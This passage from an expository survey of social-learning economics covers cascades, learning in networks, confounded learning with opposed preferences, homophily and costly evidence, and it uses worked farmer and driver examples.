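A leader whom everyone watches doesn't prevent learning if people also watch others. If each farmer sees the first farmer and one random predecessor, the group learns, because rational farmers know whose choice they are seeing and give it the right weight. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this with Smith and Sørensen's model of random samples, in which agents don't know whom they have sampled. Learning fails in that model if some individual is sampled too often.

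### The improvement principle

The main theorem is that agents always learn if private beliefs are unbounded and the network has expanding observations. The proof uses the improvement principle, which compares how often an agent and a single neighbour are right. The agent can be right as often as the neighbour by copying the neighbour's choice. With unbounded beliefs, the agent can do strictly better by copying except when a private signal is strong enough to outweigh that choice.

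In the unbounded example, suppose a farmer sees one predecessor, who is wrong with probability e. The farmer should choose differently only if their private belief that the predecessor is right is below e.

- If the predecessor is right, the farmer departs with probability e². This adds (1 − e)e² to the chance of error.
- If the predecessor is wrong, the farmer departs with probability e(2 − e). This removes e²(2 − e) from the chance of error.

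The farmer's own chance of error is therefore

e + (1 − e)e² − e²(2 − e) = e − e²

If each farmer sees only the one before, the chance of error falls from 25% for the first farmer to 19%, 15% and 13% for the next three, and to about 7% for the tenth. It can't level off above zero, because whenever one farmer's chance of error, e, is positive, the next farmer's is lower by e². Acemoglu and colleagues derive a minimum improvement that holds for all unbounded signals. In this example it is only e⁴/32, far below the actual e², but the proof requires only that it be positive whenever e is.

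Farmers with several neighbours could pick the best-informed one and ignore the rest. Those who make full use of everything they see must do at least as well, so the proof doesn't require working out what they infer.

1. Suppose that from some date on, every farmer is wrong at most 25% of the time.
2. By expanding observations, almost every farmer who comes late enough sees someone who acted after that date.
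3. Such a farmer can improve on that person, and so is wrong at most about 19% of the time, with a small allowance for the chance of seeing nobody recent.
4. This gives a lower limit on errors from a later date on, and the argument starts again.

The limits keep falling and must converge to zero. But the dates may be very far apart, so the theorem guarantees little about the speed of convergence.

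The principle also depends on neighbours making sensible use of what they see. *Too Much Information & The Death of Political Consensus* (Cremin, 2023) adds some agents who reject what they learn from others when it points too strongly to a conclusion they dislike. If an agent sees a fixed number of people, there is always some chance that all of them have done this and that their choices reflect little beyond their own private evidence. Even unbiased agents then learn only if the number of people they see directly grows without limit.

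### Why there is no longer a martingale

The martingale argument fails here, as it does with random samples, because there is no single public belief to follow. A neighbour may have relied on choices that the farmer can't see.

Seeing a farmer adopt the seed rather than reject it can also make a later farmer less confident that the seed is good. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, with the same signals as above, farmers 2 to 7 each see only the first farmer, and the eighth sees all seven. Suppose the first farmer and three of the next six reject the seed, while the other three adopt it. Although rejections lead by four to three, the eighth farmer should be 96% sure that the seed is good. If the first farmer had adopted and the other six had chosen as before, this figure would be 4%.

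This happens because farmers 2 to 7 tend strongly to copy the first. If the first farmer was right, each of them departs with probability 1/16, so three departures out of six would be very unlikely. If the first farmer was wrong, each departs with probability 7/16, and an even split is unsurprising. One more adoption can therefore make the seed look much worse, which rules out the usual ways of tracking beliefs. The improvement principle avoids this problem by tracking only how often each agent is right.

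### When a few people see nobody

If private beliefs are bounded, asymptotic learning fails in most networks, just as it does when each agent observes all predecessors. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that it fails when each agent observes at most one predecessor. They also prove that it fails when each agent observes at most some fixed number of predecessors and the position of the latest one observed grows without bound as the sequence of agents continues.

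But they also found random networks in which agents learn however weak their signals are. In the simplest, agent n sees nobody with probability r(n) and otherwise sees the whole history. Agents learn if r(n) tends to zero and the sum of r(n) over all agents is infinite, as when r(n) = 1/n.

Suppose farmers have private signals that are correct with probability 0.7, and they are in a cascade of adoption with public odds of 3 to 1 that the seed is good. Farmers who see the history adopt whatever their signals. Only a farmer who saw nobody and had a "bad" signal rejects, so a rejection multiplies the odds by 3/7, lowering them to about 1.3. The next farmers to see the record then follow their own signals again. An adoption during the cascade raises the odds very slightly, because the farmer may have seen nobody, and such a farmer is more likely to adopt if the seed is good. If there are endless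 farmers who see nobody, the public belief can't settle at any level short of certainty.

Each part of the condition is needed. If r(n) stayed at 10%, new evidence would keep arriving, but the 10% of farmers who see nobody would still be wrong 30% of the time. If r(n) were 1/n², fewer than two farmers on average would ever see nobody, and a wrong cascade could last forever. If r(n) is 1/n, new evidence never stops arriving, but it arrives very slowly, since only about 14 of the first million farmers see nobody.

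Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the network must be random. If every farmer with a prime number saw nobody, each of them would be wrong 30% of the time, and the group would fail to learn by the strict definition. This failure is mostly a matter of definition, because everyone else would see an endless supply of independent choices and learn. Random isolation causes the same kind of mistake but spreads it over so many farmers that each one's chance of error tends to zero.

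### A weaker standard: information diffusion

Lobel and Sadler (2015), in *Information diffusion in networks through social learning*, argue that asymptotic learning is often too strict a test. Suppose most buyers know nothing about a new product, but a few understand it well enough to be 95% sure whether it is worth buying. If everyone ends up choosing correctly 95% of the time, the group has gained a great deal, even though it has failed to learn by the usual definition.

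They say that information diffuses if late agents do at least as well as an imaginary expert who acts alone and always gets one of the strongest possible signals. If the strongest signals have a likelihood ratio of K in both directions, the expert is right with probability K/(K + 1), the lower end of the earlier K-to-K² range. If beliefs are unbounded, the expert is virtually certain to be right, and diffusion is the same as asymptotic learning.

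When neighbourhoods are independent, a network diffuses information for all kinds of signals if and only if it has expanding observations. This holds whether private beliefs are bounded or unbounded. Lobel and Sadler also prove that information has always diffused by the time a cascade begins, since even the strongest private signal can't outweigh what the agents in a cascade have learned from others.

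Diffusion is sometimes very easy to achieve. If signals take only two equally reliable values, everyone is already as accurate as the expert. Diffusion is also easy if strong evidence exists on one side only. Suppose the best evidence for a seed can raise its probability from 50% to 99%, but the best evidence against it lowers it only to 49%. The expert then gets the strong signal 2% of the time and is correct about 52% of the time.

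### When people know different things about the network

Neighbourhoods are often correlated. Lobel and Sadler imagine a diner who sees a long queue outside a restaurant. If the people in it arrived one by one, some of them probably had good reasons for joining. If they all came on a tour bus and followed the guide, the queue tells the diner little more than one person's opinion would. The diner's inference should depend on beliefs about who was watching whom, and different diners may reasonably hold different beliefs.

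Expanding observations no longer guarantees diffusion. Suppose some farmers observe nobody. Such farmers keep appearing forever, though ever more rarely, and everyone else observes only the most recent of them. Each farmer almost surely observes someone fairly late in the sequence, but that person acted only on their own signal. With the signals from the unbounded example, accuracy stays at about 81%, as it does when everyone observes the first farmer. Lobel and Sadler show that diffusion requires expanding subnetworks, meaning that the number of people an agent observes, directly or through others, must grow without limit.

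Even this isn't enough. In another of their networks, almost every farmer sees two people, one at the end of a long chain of observation and one who saw nobody, but can't tell which is which. When the two disagree, their choices cancel out and the farmer has to rely on a private signal alone. With the same signals as before, farmers continue to be wrong about 10% of the time.

In other networks, people can appear overconfident even though they reason correctly from what they see. In one example, there is an even chance that every farmer observes the one before, forming an unbroken chain. Otherwise, the chain breaks from time to time, and a run of farmers has to rebuild it from someone who observed nobody. Farmers in such a run know only that they observe their immediate predecessor. Because this is much more common when the chain is unbroken, they conclude that it almost certainly is, trust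 their predecessor far too much and add almost no information of their own. The last person in the run is therefore hardly better informed than the isolated person who started it. A planner who knew the whole network could fix the problem.

These networks are contrived, and Lobel and Sadler also prove that diffusion still occurs under many kinds of correlation. It occurs if each agent has a long chain of observation that is certain to exist. It also occurs if newcomers each see one person and are more likely to see people who already have many connections, a common model of how real networks grow. In that model, a newcomer learns nothing about how well informed a person was from happening to see them. A shock that affects everyone, such as an internet outage, doesn't prevent diffusion either, provided that people remain well enough connected in every case.

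Lobel and Sadler infer that people should learn better when they can see who is connected to whom. As a test, they suggest asking members of a network what they believe about its structure. If the answers differ widely, the members are likely to misread one another's choices.

### Sparse networks and dense networks

The results so far concern the long run. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, ask which network is best for the last agent in a group of fixed size. They prove that a network can be the single best one for some signals and starting beliefs if and only if the last agent sees everyone else, whatever the links among the others. An extra link can't hurt the agent who gains it, but it changes what later agents can learn from that agent's choice.

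Their simplest example has three farmers, each with a signal that is right 90% of the time, and a farmer who is indifferent rejects the seed. In a star network, the first two farmers see nobody and the third sees both. The first two farmers' choices reveal their signals, so the third can follow the majority of the three signals and be right 97.2% of the time.

In a complete network, the second farmer also sees the first farmer's choice. If the first rejects, the second rejects with either signal, because a "good" signal only brings the odds back to even. The third farmer then can't tell what the second's signal was and rejects too, even when the second and third signals were both "good". The second farmer is right 90% of the time in both networks, so seeing the first farmer's choice doesn't improve the second's accuracy, and it lowers the third's accuracy to 93.6%.

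The size of the gap depends on what indifferent farmers do. If they followed their own signals, the second farmer's choice would always reveal that farmer's signal, and the two networks would be equally good for a third farmer. The star would become better only with a fifth farmer, who would be right 99.1% of the time instead of 98.5%.

Dense networks have their own advantage when some signals are much stronger than others. Noguchi and colleagues change the signals so that the strongest "good" signal is proof, while an ordinary "good" signal is weak. In the star, an adoption could come from either signal. In the complete network, a farmer who adopts after seeing a rejection must have proof, and everyone who sees both choices knows it. This is an example of the overturning principle, which requires others to see the choice that the dissenter overturned. The third farmer's accuracy is slightly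 higher in the complete network (77.1%) than in the star (76.6%).

To find out which effect is stronger, Noguchi and colleagues assume that each agent gets proof with probability ε and otherwise gets an ordinary signal of accuracy p. Even a tiny chance of proof removes the ties in the first example, because the first farmer might have had proof. A second farmer with only an ordinary signal therefore always copies the first.

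Let q = ε + (1 − ε)p, the chance that a farmer acting alone is right. The network makes no difference to a third farmer who has proof. A third farmer with an ordinary signal is right with the following probabilities:

- In the star, q² + 2q(1 − q)p, because the third farmer follows the other two if they agree and the private signal if they don't.
- In the complete network, q + (1 − q)ε, because the third farmer is right if the first was, or if the second had proof that the first was wrong.

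The complete network is better if ε is greater than q(2p − 1). With p = 0.9, more than 78% of farmers would need proof.

For larger groups, Noguchi and colleagues compare networks in which the first M agents act without seeing anyone and all the others see everyone before them. With an odd number of agents, the best M falls as proof becomes more common. The best network is at first the star, where everyone but the last agent acts alone, then networks with successively smaller even values of M, and finally the complete network.

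| Accuracy of ordinary signals | Star is best for every odd group size if the chance of proof is at most | Complete network is best if the chance of proof is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4% | 13% |
| 70% | 12% | 32% |
| 90% | 62% | 78% |

When the chance of proof is above the first threshold, the best number of people acting alone stops growing once the group is large enough. More accurate ordinary signals raise both thresholds, because copying then wastes more evidence.

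Noguchi and colleagues found a similar pattern in computations with several smooth distributions of private beliefs, especially those with many beliefs near 0 and 1. But the pattern isn't universal, because when private beliefs followed a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, spreading them out only changed the best arrangement from one where all but the last agent act alone to one where all but the last two do. All these comparisons also assume that agents correctly account for overlap in what they see. Naive agents, who don't, can do much worse in dense networks.

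The network that is best for the last agent may be worse for the others. In a large star network with 90% accurate signals, the last farmer is almost certain to be right, but everyone else is right only 90% of the time. In a complete network where indifferent farmers reject, later farmers are right about 94% of the time. Noguchi and colleagues show that even when everyone's payoff counts, any pattern of links among the earlier agents can be best for some combination of signals and starting beliefs.

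## People who want different things: confounded learning and homophily

In most of the models so far, agents have different information but the same preferences. When preferences differ too, a choice is harder to interpret. Lobel (2009), in *Social Networks*, gives the example of a stranger who enters a Japanese restaurant instead of the similarly priced Italian one next door. If the stranger has heard that the Japanese food is better, you have reason to follow. If the stranger simply likes sushi more than pasta, you learn nothing about quality from the choice. A rational observer who can't ask the stranger has to weigh the two explanations by how common each taste is.

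### Drivers with opposite aims

Smith and Sørensen showed that this ambiguity can stop learning altogether. In their example, 70% of drivers on a Texas highway are going to Houston and 30% to Dallas, and each chooses between a high road and a low road. In state A, the high road is better for Houston and the low road for Dallas. In state B, it is the other way round. Drivers see which road earlier drivers took but not where they were going.

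Suppose the private belief q that the state is A has density 2q in state A and 2(1 − q) in state B, as in the earlier unbounded example. Houston drivers take the high road only if they are at least 90% sure of state A, while Dallas drivers take the low road only if they are at least 70% sure of state A. If the public belief is 50%, each driver relies on the private signal alone. A private belief is above 90% with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%, in state A and 0.1², or 1%, in state B. The same calculation for Dallas drivers gives the second row.

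| Share taking the high road | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Houston drivers | 19% | 1% |
| Dallas drivers | 49% | 91% |
| All drivers | 28% | 28% |

Each group responds strongly to its evidence, but the responses cancel out. In either state, 28% of drivers take the high road, so the traffic carries no information about the state, and the public belief stays at 50% no matter how many cars go by. This is confounded learning, in which actions keep varying but their frequencies are the same in every state.

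Unlike agents in a cascade, every driver here uses a private signal. The choices would be very informative if destinations were visible, because a Houston driver is 19 times as likely to take the high road in state A as in state B. Private beliefs are also unbounded, which would guarantee learning if all the drivers were going to the same place. The confounding Danenberg and Wolitzky found with harvests has a different cause, since everyone there wanted the same thing but choices were hidden.

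Someone who only counted cars might not notice the problem. If all the drivers knew that the state was B, 30% of them would take the high road, which is close to 28%.

### When beliefs get stuck

Suppose the public odds of state A are 2 to 1 instead of even. Now 32% of drivers take the high road in state A and 26% do in state B, so a driver who takes it raises the odds to 2.46, and one who takes the low road lowers them to 1.84. When the odds of state A are below even, taking the high road is evidence for state B and taking the low road is evidence for state A. The evidence from each choice weakens as the odds approach even, so the odds never cross from one side of even to the other.

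Near even odds, each driver on the high road multiplies the distance from even by about 1.18, and each driver on the low road multiplies it by about 0.93. With 28% of drivers on the high road, these multipliers average one, as the martingale property requires. But they compound, so after 100 drivers, 28 of them on the high road, the distance has shrunk to about 55% of what it was. Smith and Sørensen prove that a confounding belief attracts nearby beliefs in this way for all but exceptional parameters. The argument would fail, for example, if the shares in the two states touched at that belief without crossing, because both multipliers would then be one.

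The drivers can still learn the truth. If they start out thinking that state A has a probability of two thirds, the public belief in A must end at either 50% or 100%. Its expected final value is two thirds, so there is a one-third chance that the drivers learn the truth and a two-thirds chance that they get stuck at 50%. They learn the state half the time if it is A and never if it is B.

Smith and Sørensen also show that confounding requires at least two groups with opposed preferences. With unbounded private beliefs, the groups must also differ enough in how much evidence they need. In this example, the odds at which the groups switch roads must differ by a factor of more than 7/3, the ratio of their sizes. If both groups switched at the same odds, the Houston drivers' response would always outweigh the other group's, and everyone would learn.

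With two groups, two actions and smoothly distributed bounded beliefs, a confounding belief almost always exists, provided both groups still use their signals at some public beliefs. At one end of the range of such beliefs only the Houston drivers respond to evidence, and at the other only the Dallas drivers do, so the two responses must cancel somewhere in between. With three or more roads and unbounded beliefs, confounding would require a coincidence, because a single public belief would have to equalise the shares on several roads at once.

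Confounded learning is fragile even with two roads. Suppose the low road has a toll on some days, and everyone knows which days. On those days, Houston drivers take the high road if they are 80% sure of state A, and Dallas drivers take the low road only if they are 80% sure of state A. At a public belief of 50%, the high road then attracts 44% of drivers in state A and 32% in state B, so the traffic reveals something about the state. Wang (2021), in *Fragility of Confounded Learning*, proves that if a public change in payoffs keeps recurring at random, confounded learning disappears for almost all signals and almost all sizes of the change. Herds can still form when private beliefs are bounded. Since real payoffs vary, opposed preferences seem more likely to delay learning for a long time than to prevent it permanently.

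### How varied tastes can help

In *Social Learning with Private and Common Values*, Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2003) reached the opposite conclusion about diversity. In their model, each person's payoff depends on the state and on a private taste for each action. Under weak conditions, the sequence of choices always reveals the state, even with bounded private beliefs.

For example, suppose each of the farmers with signals of accuracy 0.7 adopts the new seed if the probability that it is good exceeds a personal threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. A farmer who dislikes the old seed may have a threshold of 20%, and one who dreads change may have a threshold of 90%.

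In the original example, all the thresholds were 50% and a cascade began when the public belief reached 75.3%. At that belief, a "good" signal makes a farmer 88% sure that the seed is good, and a "bad" signal leaves the farmer 57% sure. Farmers with thresholds between these figures, about 31% of the total, still follow their signals. The next farmer adopts with probability 78% if the seed is good and 66% if it is bad, so the choice is informative. At any public belief short of certainty, some farmers' thresholds lie between the beliefs that the two signals would produce, so the public belief can settle only on the truth.

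Learning of this kind can be slow. When the odds are 99 to 1, one more adoption raises them only to about 99.75 to 1. Goeree and colleagues found that beliefs may concentrate on a wrong state for a long time and then shift suddenly to the right one.

The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about the direction in which people respond to evidence. The farmers' preferences are monotonic in the state, meaning that evidence for the seed never makes any farmer less willing to adopt it. Farmers need different amounts of evidence, but their responses can't cancel out because they all go the same way. Evidence for state A, by contrast, draws Houston drivers to the high road and Dallas drivers away from it. Lobel and Sadler (2016), in *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, identify this as the key difference between the models.

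With bounded signals, learning also requires tastes varied enough that somebody always responds to new evidence. If all farmers' thresholds lie between 10% and 90%, everyone adopts once the odds exceed 21 to 1, because even a "bad" signal leaves the odds above 9 to 1. Cascades can still occur, but they are wrong less than 5% of the time, compared with about 25% when all thresholds are 50%. Lobel proves in general that when everyone sees the full history, a wider range of tastes allows greater long-run accuracy, and an unlimited range ensures learning whatever the signals.

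People must also act on their own tastes. In *Conformity Concerns*, Orzach (2026) studies people who want to match their peers' preferences but are unsure what those are. As public beliefs become more precise, the desire to conform influences choices more, and choices eventually become permanently uninformative. If the desire is strong, people can remain wrong about both the state and one another's preferences.

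### Seeing only one neighbour

Varied tastes reduce accuracy when each farmer sees only the previous farmer's choice. Lobel considers a case with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the same unbounded private beliefs as in the drivers' example. The first farmer chooses correctly 67% of the time, and accuracy then levels off at 72%. If every farmer's threshold were 50%, accuracy would rise to 100%.

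The improvement principle, on which learning in such chains depends, fails when farmers' thresholds vary. If the previous farmer is right 90% of the time, a farmer with a threshold of 50% can combine that choice with a private signal and be right 91% of the time. When thresholds vary, the next farmer is right only 86% of the time on average. Some farmers have such strong tastes that they knowingly accept a high risk of error, and their successors can't tell which choices came from such farmers.

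The damage depends heavily on how much tastes differ. The table shows the results of Lobel and Sadler's formula for the same signals, assuming each farmer is equally likely to have either threshold and nobody knows the previous farmer's threshold.

| Farmers' thresholds | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|
| 40% or 60% | 100% |
| 30% or 70% | 99% |
| 20% or 80% | 74% |

Learning succeeds completely only if strong tastes are much rarer than strong signals. Lobel and Sadler prove that if each agent sees at most one other and thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, no distribution of signals is enough for complete learning. For any signals and any fixed limit on the number of neighbours each agent sees, some distribution of tastes prevents learning in every network within that limit. But where tastes are similar enough for the improvement principle to hold, the guaranteed speed of learning is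 the same as with identical tastes.

Knowing the neighbour's taste doesn't always help either. In another of Lobel and Sadler's examples, eager farmers with thresholds of 20% alternate with cautious farmers with thresholds of 80%, and everyone knows this. Suppose cautious farmers reject good seed at least a quarter of the time. An eager farmer who sees a cautious one reject should still think there is at least a 20% chance that the seed is good, and so should adopt if a private signal favours it. Private signals favour bad seed a quarter of the time, so eager farmers adopt bad seed at least that often. By the same reasoning, the cautious farmers who follow them reject good seed at least a quarter of the time. The errors therefore continue forever, even though some private signals are strong enough to overcome any doubt.

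### When it helps to watch people like oneself

Homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, here means observing people with similar tastes. In a sparse network, where nobody sees more than some fixed number of others, homophily restores the improvement principle, because a farmer who copies someone with the same threshold does as well as that person. Lobel and Sadler prove that if private beliefs are unbounded, agents learn when late agents can almost surely pick out a neighbour whose taste is very close to their own and the links to these neighbours form chains long enough to bring in evidence from ever more people.

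They show how much homophily this takes in networks where each farmer sees one predecessor at random. For the nth farmer, the predecessor whose tastes are closest has weight n^δ in the draw, and everyone else has weight 1. If δ is 1, the 101st farmer sees the closest match about half the time, and so does the 10,001st. If δ is 1.5, the 101st sees the closest match 91% of the time and the 10,001st 99%. With unbounded private beliefs and thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%, farmers learn if and only if δ is greater than 1, because the chance of seeing someone with very different tastes shrinks to zero only then.

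Lobel and Sadler cite a field study by Conley and Udry in which farmers learned more about agricultural techniques from others with similar wealth. This suggests that people find the choices of others like them more useful, but it doesn't show that groups with more homophily end up closer to the truth.

### When it helps to watch people unlike oneself

In a dense network, where late agents see almost everyone before them, agents can learn the truth even if each choice carries very little information, much as a large poll can, as long as the choices don't all repeat the same evidence. Varied tastes help because they keep some people acting on their own signals. Lobel and Sadler extend Goeree and colleagues' result to networks with gaps, as long as agents can tell who belongs to their own densely connected group and the group keeps including people with every kind of taste.

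Extreme homophily removes this variety. Suppose that farmers with thresholds below 50% (the eager group) see only one another, as do those with higher thresholds (the cautious group), and that signals again have accuracy 0.7. Once the eager group's shared evidence puts the odds that the seed is good above 7 to 3, all its members plant it whatever their signals, and they may go on planting a bad seed forever. They can't get stuck rejecting a good one, because some members have thresholds close to zero and will try the seed on slight evidence. The cautious group may reject a good seed forever, but it can't get stuck planting a bad one.

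If both groups are stuck in this way, even someone who sees the whole population may learn nothing. When the groups are equally large and the observer can't tell who belongs to which, about half the farmers adopt and half reject, whether the seed is good or bad.

A little contact between the groups is enough to prevent this. Lobel and Sadler prove that when tastes cover the full range, both groups learn if and only if each keeps making new observations of the other, however rarely. A single choice from the other group can be very informative because it reflects everything that group has learned so far. Contact must go in both directions, and it can't be limited to a fixed set of early members. If contact is very rare, learning may take a very long time.

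## When evidence costs effort: relying on what others found

So far, every farmer has received a private signal without effort. In practice, gathering evidence usually takes work. A farmer has to plant a trial plot, and an employee choosing a health insurance plan has to read the terms. Either can avoid the work by copying neighbours or colleagues who have presumably done it. Benefiting from other people's effort without contributing any is called free-riding.

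### Why a fixed cost ends learning

Suppose the prize for choosing correctly instead of wrongly is 1. If the public belief that the seed is good is 0.99, a farmer who simply adopts it is wrong 1% of the time. Even a perfect test would only remove that 1% risk, so it is worth at most 0.01. If every test costs more than that, nobody tests, everyone adopts, and the public belief stays where it is. For any cost c, testing stops at the latest when the belief passes 1 − c.

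Unbounded private beliefs don't prevent this. Somewhere there is a test result strong enough to overturn the crowd, but nobody pays to get it.

Imperfect tests stop being worthwhile earlier than perfect ones. In the earlier examples with unbounded signals, each adoption adds 2 to the public odds. If the crowd is wrong with probability u, a farmer who copies it is also wrong with probability u, and one who also tests is wrong with probability u − u², so a test is worth u². If a test costs slightly more than 0.01, testing stops once u falls to 10%, which takes only four adoptions in a row. A perfect test would then still be worth about ten times its cost. The group ends up wrong almost 10% of the time, although it would be certain to learn the truth if tests cost nothing. Reducing the cost of a test by a factor of 100 reduces the final error only about tenfold.

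With signals of accuracy 0.7, learning stops after the first farmer if testing takes any effort at all. Once the first farmer has tested and adopted, a "bad" result would only bring the second farmer's odds back to even. The test can't improve the second farmer's choice, so it isn't worth the effort. Every later farmer copies the first and is right 70% of the time, compared with 75% or 84% when signals take no effort to get.

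Ivanik and Lukyanov (2025), in *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, prove that if every purchase of evidence carries a fixed fee, the expected number of purchases is at most p(1 − p) divided by the square of the fee, where p is the starting probability that the seed is good. When p is 1/2, a fee of 0.1 allows at most 25 purchases on average, and a fee of 0.01 allows at most 2,500. The limit holds however many farmers there are and whatever tests they can choose from.

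### When evidence is almost free for somebody

Learning can continue if costs differ between people and some people's costs are arbitrarily close to zero. Mueller-Frank and Pai (2016) prove this in *Social Learning with Costly Search*. In their model, each agent sees all earlier choices, tries one option for free, learns its quality exactly, and can then try another at a private search cost. Asymptotic learning occurs if and only if search costs are not bounded away from zero, meaning that no positive minimum applies to everyone. With two options, the chance that the nth agent chooses wrongly then falls roughly like 1/n.

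Suppose there are two seeds, each equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1. A farmer first tries the seed that the previous farmer chose and finds that its quality is 0.6. If nobody has compared the two seeds, the other is better with probability 40%, and trying it would gain the farmer 0.08 on average. If someone has compared them and chosen this one, there is nothing to gain. The expected gain from trying the other seed is therefore 0.08 times the probability that nobody has compared them.

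If the lowest search cost is 0.02, farmers stop searching once the probability that nobody has compared the seeds falls below 25%. Just below that threshold, there is still about a 10% chance that the other seed is better. If search costs extend down to zero, some later farmer will always find a search worthwhile, and the probability that nobody has compared the seeds keeps falling.

Ali (2018), in *Herding with costly information*, extends this to imperfect evidence. Ali calls a test affordable if, for every positive budget, however small, some fixed share of agents could run the test within it. What learning requires then depends on the decision:

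- If any change in belief changes the best action, as when farmers state exact probabilities, agents learn if and only if some informative test is affordable. The test can be very weak.
- If the action that is best under certainty is also best near certainty, as with any choice from a finite list, agents learn if affordable tests can produce any required degree of confidence in either direction. They fail to learn if, below some budget, there is a ceiling on the strength of evidence in both directions.

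In both cases, learning continues because evidence that could change a decision always has some value, and for somebody that value exceeds the effort of getting it. For a yes-or-no choice, low effort alone is not enough to keep learning going. After the first adoption, nobody would run a test of accuracy 0.7, however little effort it took.

When farmers state their beliefs, the same weak test always has some value, but few farmers run it. Suppose a farmer's loss is the square of the distance between the stated probability and the truth, and the effort of testing, measured on the same scale, is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. At a public belief of 0.9, about one farmer in 17 finds the test worth the effort. At 0.99, about one in 1,350 does. The group is certain to learn the truth, but nearly everyone repeats what the previous farmer said.

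The network can sometimes substitute for low search costs. *Collective Search in Networks* (Lomys 2023) shows that late agents in suitable networks can do as well as an isolated agent with the lowest search cost, even when that cost is well above zero. This holds if agents who observe nobody become ever rarer but never stop appearing.

### When people can buy a little evidence

Learning can also continue when everyone has the same costs, if very small amounts of evidence cost almost nothing. In *Social learning and costly information acquisition* (Burguet and Vives, 2000), agents estimate an unknown number, such as the average yield of a seed. Each agent chooses how precise a private signal to buy and sees a noisy average of earlier estimates. Precision is again one divided by the variance.

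An agent whose public information has precision τ, and who buys a signal of precision s at a cost C(s), expects a total loss of

1/(τ + s) + C(s)

The first small amount of precision reduces the first term at a rate of 1/τ² and adds cost at a rate of C′(0), the slope of the cost function at zero. When C is smooth and convex, agents acquire no evidence once 1/τ² is no greater than C′(0). If each unit of precision costs 0.01, they stop when public precision reaches 10. Burguet and Vives prove that public precision grows without limit if and only if C′(0) = 0, because only then is some evidence worth acquiring at every level of public precision.

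Even then, learning is slow. Vives gives a formula for the rate when a signal's cost is proportional to a power of its precision. If the cost is proportional to the square of precision, public precision grows like the seventh root of the number of rounds, compared with the cube root when signals are free. Halving the typical error then takes about 16,000 times as many rounds, instead of 64 times.

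Gathering evidence on one question can take attention away from another. In *Two-Dimensional Information Acquisition in Social Learning*, Bobkova and Mass (2023) give each agent a fixed amount of attention to divide between a question that everyone shares and one that matters only to that agent. A farmer, for example, might study the valley's climate or her own field. The group learns the answer to the shared question if and only if an agent who starts to study it gives up nothing, at the margin, on the personal one.

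Suppose the two questions matter equally, and farmers begin with a precision of 1 on each. Each farmer can add one unit of precision, divided between the two questions. The first farmer puts half of it toward the climate. If later farmers see all earlier evidence, the second puts a quarter toward the climate and the third an eighth. Their shared precision on the climate approaches 2 but never exceeds it, even though one farmer could have reached 2 by studying only the climate.

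In this example, learning stops because, given what others have found, each farmer gains more from studying their own field than from studying the climate further. Farmers see one another's evidence directly, so the problem is not that choices hide information.

### When looking at others is what costs

Making it costly to observe others can have the opposite effect, because people who don't observe others have to rely on their own information. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation*, Song (2018) assumes that private signals are free but that seeing a limited number of earlier choices has a cost c. After seeing their signals, agents decide whether to observe others and, if so, whom.

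When observation is free and private beliefs are unbounded, agents choose to watch someone recent and the group learns. When observation has a cost c, an agent who is already more than 1 − c sure wouldn't observe even if doing so revealed the truth, so some agents keep making mistakes. The best possible outcome is then that agents who observe almost always choose correctly. Song proves that, if some private signals are strong enough to make an agent this sure, the group reaches that outcome if and only if the number of choices an agent can see grows without limit. Seeing one recent choice is no longer enough, because there is always a fixed chance that the person who made it observed no one and was wrong.

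For the unbounded signals used above and a cost of 0.1, suppose first that each farmer can pay to see the whole history. About 20% of farmers are more than 90% sure from their own signals and don't look. One in twenty of these is wrong, so overall accuracy approaches 99%. If each farmer can pay to see only the previous choice, Song's equations give a long-run accuracy of 1 − c, or 90%. (The paper's printed formula, 1 − 4c², leaves out the mistakes of farmers who copy someone who was wrong.)

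Song proves that when private beliefs are bounded, a range of positive observation costs produces higher long-run accuracy than free observation. Suppose 1% of farmers have signals that are 95% accurate and the rest have signals that are 60% accurate. The strongest signal has a likelihood ratio of 19, so by the K-to-K² range, the herd is right at most 99.7% of the time if observation is free.

Now suppose observation costs 0.06. The well-informed farmers never observe others, because doing so could reduce their risk of error by at most 0.05. They always act on their own signals, which gives the others an endless supply of independent evidence. Late farmers with weak signals do observe others and are almost always right. The only remaining mistakes come from the well-informed farmers, and overall accuracy approaches 99.95%.

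These farmers are worse off despite their higher accuracy. Free observation would already make them right at least 95% of the time, so the cost of 0.06 exceeds what they gain from being more accurate. A planner could avoid this loss by charging a fee and returning the proceeds in equal shares.

Other work also finds that the effect depends on the size of the cost. *Herding with Costs to Observation* (Nei, 2019) finds that observation costs can make a correct herd more or less likely. A laboratory experiment in *Social Learning through Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Hyndman, 2012) supports the prediction that a small positive cost improves decisions. But participants tended to conform, and their predictions often became less accurate when they paid to see others.

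### What free-riding costs those who come later

A farmer deciding whether to test compares the cost only with their own benefit. With the same unbounded signals as before, public odds of 9 to 1, and a test that costs slightly more than 0.01, testing would reduce the farmer's chance of error from 10% to 9%. That gain of 0.01 is slightly less than the cost, so the farmer copies the crowd. But if the farmer did test, everyone who came later could copy the farmer's choice, and their chance of error would also fall to 9%. With a thousand later farmers, the test would produce a total gain of about 10 for a cost of about 0.01.

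How much testing is worthwhile for the group therefore depends on how much weight later people get. Burguet and Vives find that agents acting on their own gather too little evidence. If C′(0) is positive, their public precision stays bounded, whereas under the best policy it tends to infinity as the planner comes to value future agents as much as present ones. A planner who gives future agents less weight may also stop short of certainty, and Ali proves that this happens whenever every test takes at least some fixed amount of effort.

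Even when tests are free, farmers still tend to follow the crowd. With unbounded signals, a planner can restore learning by covering the whole cost of testing for everyone, provided that farmers take the tests. With weaker signals, learning also depends on whether farmers see earlier choices before making their own. The table compares the policies for signals of accuracy 0.7.

| Policy | Long-run accuracy |
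|---|---|
| Farmers pay for their own tests | 70% |
| The planner pays for all tests | 75% or 84%, depending on how farmers break ties |
| The first 25 farmers must test and choose without seeing anyone | About 98% |

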